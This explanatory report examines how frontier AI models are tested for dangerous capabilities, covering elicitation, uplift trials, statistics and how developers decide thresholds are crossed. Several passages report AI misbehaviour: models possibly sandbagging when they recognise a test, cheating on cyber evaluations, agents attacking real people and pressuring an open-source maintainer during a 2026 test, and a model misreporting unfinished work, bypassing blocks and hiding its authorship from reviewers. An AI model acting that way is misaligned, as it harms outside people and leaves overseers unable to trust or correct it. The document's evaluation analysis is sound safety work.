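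Further training can add abilities that no prompt would bring out. The evaluator trains the model on problems similar to those in the test, then measures it again. This requires computing power, suitable examples and access that outside evaluators often lack. The training may also teach the model something new, and the result then shows what an attacker with the same examples could achieve. That matters most for models with public or stolen weights. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had tried to keep dangerous knowledge out by filtering the training data. The filtering worked, but further training could undo it, so a low score before such training would be weak evidence of what the model could do afterwards.

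Expert users can divide a problem into parts, notice a wrong answer and ask a better question. The Frontier Model Forum notes that expert-led testing can explore complex scenarios more deeply than automated tests but takes longer. Experts with the right background are also scarce. Their tests show what a model can do for a skilled user, but measuring how much it helps a novice requires trials with human users.

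### When is weak elicitation good enough?

A developer whose model is far below a threshold may not need all these methods, because a wide safety buffer can make up for weak elicitation. Suppose a small model scores 20 on the laboratory test with a plain prompt and one attempt. If strong elicitation has never added more than 15 points to similar models, this one could probably reach no more than 35, far below 80, even with weeks of expert work.

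Industry practice is similar. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can usually clear a model that is behind the leading ones by showing that it does worse on general tests than a model they already consider safe. If they cannot show this, they test whether the model removes particular bottlenecks, and if none remain, they may simulate large parts of an attack.

The argument depends on how much strong elicitation would add, which evaluators can learn only by trying it on some models. Early evidence suggested that a modest allowance for stronger elicitation would be enough. METR (2024) ran agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a collection of moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's training after the initial stage had raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's further changes to prompts and tools added less, and the gains were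 not statistically significant. Anthropic's belief that its elicitation gap was small was therefore plausible in 2024.

Newer models gain more from extra compute, so an allowance for those gains that was measured on last year's model may be too small for this year's. A developer therefore can't safely reuse the same allowance for several generations of models.

A score of zero is also hard to interpret because it does not show how far the model is from success. An easier test works better for screening, since a model should start passing it well before it passes the hard one. The developer also needs to have the full test ready. If the reporting threshold is 60 and strong elicitation may add 15 points, a score of 45 under weak elicitation should trigger the full test.

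### When a model recognises the test

Models may also behave differently because they know someone is testing them. In one experiment, an agent inferred from its surroundings and its knowledge of the AI Security Institute's work that it was in an evaluation. The institute worries that such a model could deliberately do badly.

The possibility that a model is holding back can greatly weaken the evidence from a negative result. Suppose that an evaluator initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20 per cent, that harmless models always fail the test, and that a dangerous model doing its best fails only 5 per cent of the time. A failed test then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1 per cent. But if there is also a 30 per cent chance that a dangerous model would hold back and fail, a failed test lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent, which is still above the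 earlier rule's 5 per cent threshold for reporting. Even if a dangerous model doing its best never failed, the chance would still be about 7 per cent.

The 30 per cent figure is invented, and nobody can estimate the real one well, so evaluators need evidence besides the score. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also analysed the model's written reasoning and relied on OpenAI's assertions about its training and elicitation. This is sensible for an outside evaluator with limited access, but the conclusion then depends partly on the developer's claims.

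Models can fake high scores by cheating, though this is harder than faking low ones. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

### The 2026 cyber-testing incident

To match an attacker, evaluators may have to give a model internet access and switch off its safeguards, which can put outsiders at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges. AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

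In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that human vigilance had narrowly prevented it in several cases.

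The agents were trying to solve their assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. This does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond that scope in runs with the correct instructions. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

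Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without network restrictions. AISI had already said in its report that such settings were common in tests of leading models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models, also running without cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet through a mistake in the setup of an outside company's test environment, so evaluators can face the same danger even when they haven't chosen to allow internet access.

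Recognising a test may make a model act more recklessly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

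AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened controls on internet access, which staff must now justify instead of granting by default. It added monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. It also reassessed how it designs tests, including whether agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI (2026) later stated the underlying principle that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

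These precautions limit what evaluators can measure. The pause overlapped with OpenAI's announcement on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, when independent tests would have been especially useful. Attackers can also still use the open internet, so a model's score under tighter controls may understate what it could do for them. Evaluators can make tests somewhat more realistic by copying tools and documentation into the closed network. But they cannot let a model deceive people who have not agreed to take part, so social engineering will remain hard to measure. Murray and colleagues found no suitable test for it. When evaluators report a low score from a restricted test, they should list the tools and access they withheld.

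## How is uplift measured, and how much is significant?

Even a thorough capability evaluation describes only the model, whereas an uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. Few developers run uplift trials. In a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only Anthropic.

### The steps of a trial

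An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about making biological threats.

The evaluator first recruits participants who resemble the attackers in the threat model. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It ran criminal background checks and had everyone sign a confidentiality agreement, because participants may learn something dangerous. That risk is also one reason the trials stay small.

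The evaluator then forms a comparison group, preferably at random, so that the two groups differ only by chance and in whether they have the model. OpenAI gave half of the experts and half of the students internet access alone, and gave the others GPT-4 as well. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The study therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because of their expertise or because they had a more helpful model.

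All participants do the same task within the same time limit. OpenAI set five written tasks, covering stages from the first idea to release, and allowed five hours. The typical participant needed about three. A real attacker has months, and a time limit can distort the result in either direction. If the model mainly saves time, the internet group might have caught up with a few more days, so a short limit exaggerates the uplift. If the task takes longer than the limit even with help, both groups fail and the trial detects no uplift.

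Finally, graders score the work without knowing which participants had access to the model. OpenAI's graders were outside specialists who scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a prepared rubric. Blinding keeps the graders' expectations out of the scores, but it doesn't remove every bias. People with a chatbot tend to hand in longer answers, and OpenAI thought this might explain some of the chatbot group's gain in completeness.

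### The dispute over OpenAI's significance test

Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant. By convention, a gain is significant if there is less than a 5 per cent probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large.

The dispute was about how OpenAI applied this convention. An analyst who runs 20 unrelated tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5 per cent by the number of tests. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which makes 50 possible comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the significance threshold for each from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction, the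 difference would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake because it suits a search through many unrelated hypotheses, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the correction as the critics' core objection.

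Marcus was right about the correction, but some of his other evidence is weaker. He cited one task where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17 per cent of the time. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. That would happen by luck only once in 32 times if the tasks were independent, like coin flips, but they were not, because the same people did all five. If the stronger experts had been assigned to the GPT-4 group by chance, that group would have tended to do better on every task.

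An evaluator can avoid most of this argument by naming one main outcome before the trial starts. But no significance test can show whether a gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale matters, and OpenAI said it did not know. It also observed that standard statistical methods mainly limit false alarms, when missing a real danger may be far worse.

### Ratios, differences and baselines

Anthropic set thresholds in advance for its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that a score at least 5 times the control group's, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that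 a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

The control group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, a ratio of 2.53. With that control score, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached 5 in this trial. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, its limit was also out of reach, since the largest possible difference was 75 points. Only the lower figure of 2.8 could affect the result.

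The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the ratio would have reached 2.8 with no change in the Opus 4 group's scores. Anthropic gave the scores as 25 ± 13 and 63 ± 13. If the ±13 is the standard deviation among participants and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. The trial showed convincingly that Opus 4 improved the plans, but it could not show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. Anthropic treated the result as too close to that threshold to rule the danger out.

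Ratios and percentage-point differences can rank the same results differently. Suppose one model raises success from 1 to 5 per cent and another raises it from 25 to 63. The first has the larger ratio (5 versus about 2.5), but among 200 people who try, it adds 8 successes while the second adds 76. If a trial covers the whole attack, the difference is the better guide to added harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the extra successes. If the trial covers a single step, the ratio is more useful, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Reporting both, along with the control group's score, lets readers use whichever measure they need.

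The choice of baseline matters as much. The table compares Opus 4's 63 per cent with three possible baselines from Anthropic's results. The score for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is an estimate, because Anthropic tested that model in an earlier round and published only its ratio of 1.53.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 2.5 | 38 points |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 38% | about 1.7 | about 25 points |
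| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.5 | 21 points |

All three comparisons are legitimate, as are the fixed and moving baselines in companies' thresholds. But a developer that switched from the first comparison to the third between releases could report falling uplift while its models became more dangerous.

Internet-only control groups are also becoming less realistic, because search engines now answer questions with AI. Researchers have to block those answers to keep the group free of AI, so its members use a web that ordinary users no longer see. Anthropic said that it measures uplift for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, against the tools of 2023. An internet-only group approximates that baseline, though its members can also read everything people have put online since then.

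None of these figures is a probability of success, because a plan can earn 63 per cent of the marks and still have no chance of working. Every participant in the Opus 4 trial, with or without the model, made at least one critical error.

### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose that about 25 per cent of the control group and 60 per cent of the model group succeed at a task. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is approximately:

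*(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates and *n* is the number of people in each group. With 10 people per group, this gives 35 ± 40.5 points, or about −6 to +76. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes an enormous uplift of 76 points. With 100 people per group and the same success rates, the measured uplift is still 35 points, but the interval runs from about 22 to 48 and the result is clearly significant.

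"Not significant" therefore means only that the trial could not exclude zero. If the true rates are 25 and 60 per cent, a trial with 10 people per group will miss the uplift about six times in ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an uplift, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

| Success without the model | Success with it | People per group |
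|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 28 |
| 25% | 35% | 326 |
| 5% | 25% | 47 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

In the last two rows, the success rate doubles, which could double the expected harm, but a trial needs hundreds or thousands of people to detect this because so few succeed in either group. Graded scores help because they give more information about each person than a pass or a fail. On the same assumptions as before, the 38-point gain in the Opus 4 trial has an interval of about 25 to 51 points, with only nine people per group. However, a score is a less direct measure of what matters than success is.

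A rule that evaluators report only statistically significant uplift would reward small trials, because a developer that recruits fewer people is less likely to detect an uplift. A better rule would set the largest acceptable uplift beforehand and check whether the upper end of the interval falls below it. A small trial with a wide interval would then count against the developer. The trial with 10 people per group, for example, could not rule out an uplift of 50 points.

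### The virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, Anthropic's trials moved from novices to people with doctorates. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult but already published virus. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric with 18 critical-failure gates, and failing any one gate would make the whole procedure fail.

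| Group | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated, but significantly worse protocols than with Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures per protocol would be notable. If failures were independent and equally likely at every gate, about 15 per cent of protocols would have none when the average was 1.8, and fewer than 1 per cent would have none when it was 4.3. The best protocol in the Mythos Preview group had two failures. Anthropic stressed that even a perfect protocol would be hard for experts to carry out.

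The two Opus results show how unreliable comparisons between trials are. The newer Opus 4.6 seems to have helped less than Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With ten people in each group, the gap could also be due to chance.

The model did about as well alone as with a biologist, so the biologists may have added little. A trial that tests only people using the model can understate the danger if they use it badly, so adding a model-only group is useful and cheap.

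In a second trial, ten people with similar training had up to 16 hours to plan a biological catastrophe with the model's help. The graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without noting problems with it. Because the trial had no control group, it could measure the quality of the plans but not how much the model had improved them.

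### Three studies of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports three more human studies. They relate mainly to CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can substitute for scarce world-class experts.

In the chemical study, ten PhD chemists worked independently on a novel agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic described the uplift as moderate and as "significant" compared with the control group. The attack plans were plausible on paper but relied on untested physics and ran into problems of scale that the model could not solve. Participants and expert testers also found that the model made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as ones it had looked up.

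With a control group of three, only a very large difference can be distinguished from chance. If five of the seven chemists with the model had succeeded at a task and none of the three without it had, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 per cent of the time. If all seven had succeeded and all three had failed, the figure would be less than 1 per cent. Anthropic gave no scores for the two groups, so its "significant" is best read as "substantial" rather than "statistically significant".

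The biological study had five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, with the least help in acquisition and production. Reviewers stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one. Five failures out of five rule out only success rates above about 45 per cent. They may rule out even less, because all five teams chose the same broad class of agent and their plans may have shared the same faults. This study also had no group working without the model, and the uplift figures were the teams' own impressions.

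The third study produced Anthropic's strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. This requires many of the same research skills as designing a weapon but carries much less risk. Three teams had a plant-disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the specialists were world-leading experts on the crop disease in question or on resistance to it. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

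Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is a reasonable reading, but six teams is a small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. A modest specialist advantage plus some luck could also produce this result. Every team had the model, so the study did not compare people with the model to people without it.

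Nobody did the task without AI, so the comparison relies on the graders' expert guesses of how long the teams' work would have taken unaided. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5. The teams' sixteen hours equal two working days, which implies a speed-up of about 36 times, with a range of 20 to 48. If the graders meant one person's working days, these figures should be halved, because each team had two people. Even if the average estimate was five times too high, the speed-up would still be about sevenfold, which matters to an attacker with limited time or staff.

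In September, Anthropic ran the exercise again with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones. The specialists did marginally better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Together, the two rounds support the view that the model closes most of the gap between generalists and specialists on this task, but not the stronger claim that generalists with the model are better. Specialists still noticed things that the model missed, such as a conflict between two of the proposed genetic changes.

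Small panels of graders are a further weakness, because replacing one member could change the result. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but objected to how heavily the judgement depends on a few experts' subjective ratings.

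### Novices in a real laboratory

In all of these trials, the end product was a document. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do the physical work. The trial is the largest of its kind. Its funders, which included the developers' own Frontier Model Forum, had no authority over the design.

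The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results.

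Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. They submitted samples under code names, and two couriers with no part in the assessment collected them, so the staff who measured the samples did not know which group each one came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

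Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the task (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the chance of completion to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Although the trial was large, it had too few participants because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had assumed completion rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. At the actual rate of 6.6 per cent, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

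Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the model group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This second result calls for caution because it is one of several tests on several tasks, the problem that OpenAI's correction was meant to address. The model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks, 21 were reached by a larger share of the model group than of the internet group. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis that they planned only after seeing how few people had finished. It estimated that the models make success at a typical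 task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

How people used the models may explain why the benefit was small. Participants got good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers that novices could not recognise as wrong. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate procedure teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less useful, while the people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

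### Paper plans against laboratory results

Written tests have produced much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

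The two studies used different tasks and participants, so dividing 4.16 by 1.42 does not give a rate for converting written-test results into laboratory results. But the gap between the two figures is large enough to show that evaluators should not treat a ratio from a written test as a ratio of successful attacks when they calculate risk.

A written plan overstates the danger when the hard part is manual skill, equipment or persistence. It can also understate the danger, because a plan with four critical errors counts as a failure even though someone in a laboratory would discover some of those errors and ask the model for more help. Graders also can't always tell whether a new design would work. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not test the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced.

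Laboratory trials are better evidence of what people can do, but they leave out other obstacles. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project, which made the participants' work easier than an attacker's. On the other hand, the participants could not study outside the sessions and had to stop after eight weeks, and most were learning to use the models as they went. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

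The trial also shows that a lack of hands-on skill is a less consistent barrier than many people assume. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar surprise in a 2024 pilot, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory tasks. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did well, including those with only the internet. Steps like these are unlikely to be bottlenecks.

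Whether the laboratory result is reassuring depends on how much uplift is acceptable. The upper end of the pooled estimate, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in 2025, but well above the doubling that the hypothetical regulator's limit allowed when the number of attacks stayed the same. If the uncertainty is lognormal, as is usual for a ratio, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the models more than doubled success at a typical task. If doubling is the danger point, that chance is high enough to justify a report at a 5 per cent threshold, but too low to justify a halt at a 34 per cent threshold. The estimate also applies to one task at a time, and gains on several tasks multiply.

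A large gain on written tasks should be enough to trigger a report, even if a laboratory trial found no significant effect, unless that trial was large enough to rule out a dangerous uplift. A clear gain in the laboratory would be much stronger evidence than either of these results, because it would show people succeeding at work they could not do before.

Laboratory trials take too long to be used for decisions about individual releases. Participants in the Boston trial finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a far more capable model than any the participants had used. The trials could still make written tests more useful if the same people did both. Participants would first write a plan for a harmless procedure and then try to carry it out. Evaluators would then see which errors in the plans stop people from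 completing the procedure and which ones people correct in the laboratory.

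## Who decides that a threshold is crossed when the tests are inconclusive?

Laboratory trials are slow, so developers judge most new models on quicker evidence. Much of that evidence is no longer informative for the most capable models because the tests are saturated, meaning that models score too high for the results to separate safe from dangerous ability. People at the company then have to weigh expert opinion, staff experience and trends, and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

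### When models pass the tests

Many dangerous-capability tests can only rule an ability out, because a model that passes a simplified task may still be unable to do the real one. Anthropic designed its automated tests of AI research this way, and set the pass marks by estimating how many hours of human work each score represents. The table shows the results Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, along with two kinds of virology test.

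| Test | Pass mark | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small, heavily used program | 300 times faster (40 hours of human work) | 431 times |
| Forecasting from past data | Error below 5.3 (40 hours) | 4.51 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster (4 to 8 hours) | 70 times |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 (4 hours) | 29.5 |
| Writing a compiler | 90% (40 hours) | 85.3% |
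| Virology questions with images | 22.1% (the experts' average) | 56% |
| Two long virology tasks | 80% | 77% and 91% |

Mythos 5 passed all but one of the research tests, so Anthropic stopped relying on them, and three months later it didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. The company had also found that earlier runs of the language-model training test used whatever processor was available. Repeating the test on a fixed processor raised Mythos Preview's measured speed-up from 42 to 61 times. Both figures were far above the pass mark of 4, so even an error that large didn't affect whether the model passed.

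The one low virology score is not very reassuring either. Mythos 5 scored slightly below its predecessor on that task, but Anthropic found that it had written shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks, and did not think it had become less able.

Saturation also makes it easier to dismiss a worrying result. In September, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but they would apply to any high score, so the test could no longer show that a model was dangerous.

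Outside evaluators have the same trouble. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone.

### What replaces a score

The most direct replacement is a harder test. Anthropic's CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a fault that engineers later resolved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. But CoBench is another test that can only rule an ability out. Anthropic says such a model might score much higher than 85 per cent, so a score of 86 would not show that a model could replace the staff.

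In biology and chemistry, the company relies more on specialists, who plan an attack with the model's help and then rate that help. On their scale, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and the maximum of 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The specialists also rated the feasibility of the plans they had helped write, so they were partly judging their own work.

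Anthropic's staff provide another kind of evidence by using a new model in their own work before release. The company examined 886 such uses of Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, it tried to attribute its own code to a human colleague because code written by an AI agent needed a second reviewer.

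These examples are good evidence that the model could not yet work unsupervised. They are weaker evidence of how far it was from replacing a researcher, because Anthropic gave no comparable count of faults for its human staff. Some of the faults also reflect a lack of care more than a lack of ability, and a developer might correct those quickly.

Trends across models can help when no single score is conclusive. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into one capability index and checks whether new models depart from the historical trend line. Mythos Preview jumped above the line in April. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stayed about as far above it, and the company took this to mean that capability had jumped once and progress had not continued to accelerate.

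That is a reasonable reading, but the index is imprecise. In June, Mythos 5 scored 161.3 and Mythos Preview 158.9, with 95 per cent intervals of roughly three to four points either side. By September, a recalculation with new data had lowered Mythos 5's score by 1.8 points, most of the June gap between the two models. An acceleration would have to be large, or last for several models, to show clearly in the index.

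### Who makes the decision?

At Anthropic, specialists document a new model's abilities and colleagues criticise their findings. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the safety policy, then decides how the model changes the company's risk assessment. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors.

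The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, also propose changes to the policy, and these can include rewording the threshold. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust.

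Employees provide some check on them. At least 200 must receive the full Risk Report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, including to someone who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep the decision within the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can overrule that decision. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval of response plans to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

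### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

Anthropic's 2026 decisions about its biological and chemical weapons thresholds show how much can depend on judgement and wording. The company has treated many models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, because it could not rule this out. No model has officially reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its policy. The table compares the new text with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February.

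| | February wording | Wording since May |
|---|---|---|
| Help that counts | "Significantly help" to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, from design to deployment |
| Who receives it | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
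| Compared with | Nothing stated | Having to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, with only the best AI of 2023 |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Two weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and announced that the model fell short of CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It also thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

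The evidence for CB-2 included the crop-disease exercise, in which most of the generalist teams beat the specialists. Mythos 5 also did best on a test of predicting how altered versions of a harmless virus would behave, and it stayed accurate when given misleading data that made other models less accurate. Several specialists said it did work they would otherwise have asked a consultant to do.

However, reviewers found that the model rarely produced original ideas and tended toward over-complicated designs. It also carried out plans even after identifying flaws in them. Anthropic gave weight to its experience that AI performs worse in real work than on well-defined tests, especially when the user is not expert enough to steer it.

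There is a good case for the new wording. Read literally, "significantly help" covers any tool that makes research much faster, so every good research assistant would cross the threshold and it would not identify the models that matter. If a shortage of specialists is what prevents novel weapons, a model becomes far more dangerous when it can take a specialist's place. The new wording also names a baseline and a kind of team, so evaluators can test it fairly directly by comparing generalists with specialists. It is stricter about harm, because a weapon only as bad as COVID-19 now counts. Anthropic (2026) explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

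The first objection to the change is its timing, since Anthropic was presumably already testing Mythos 5 when it changed the threshold. The June system card states that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the February description of the help that counts. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the February threshold, which covered only weapons capable of harm far beyond COVID-19. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by publishing a finding under each wording, as any developer should when it changes a threshold shortly before a release.

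The new wording can also miss a real increase in risk. Suppose 20 teams already have the specialist they need, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success. A model that triples their chances adds 0.4 expected attacks. A model that only replaces specialists would add as many if it gave 40 more teams the original 1 per cent chance. The two models would be equally dangerous, but only the second could cross the new threshold. The expertise requirement is a sensible way to describe one threat, but Anthropic needs another threshold for models that make existing experts much more likely to succeed.

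### What result would have crossed the line?

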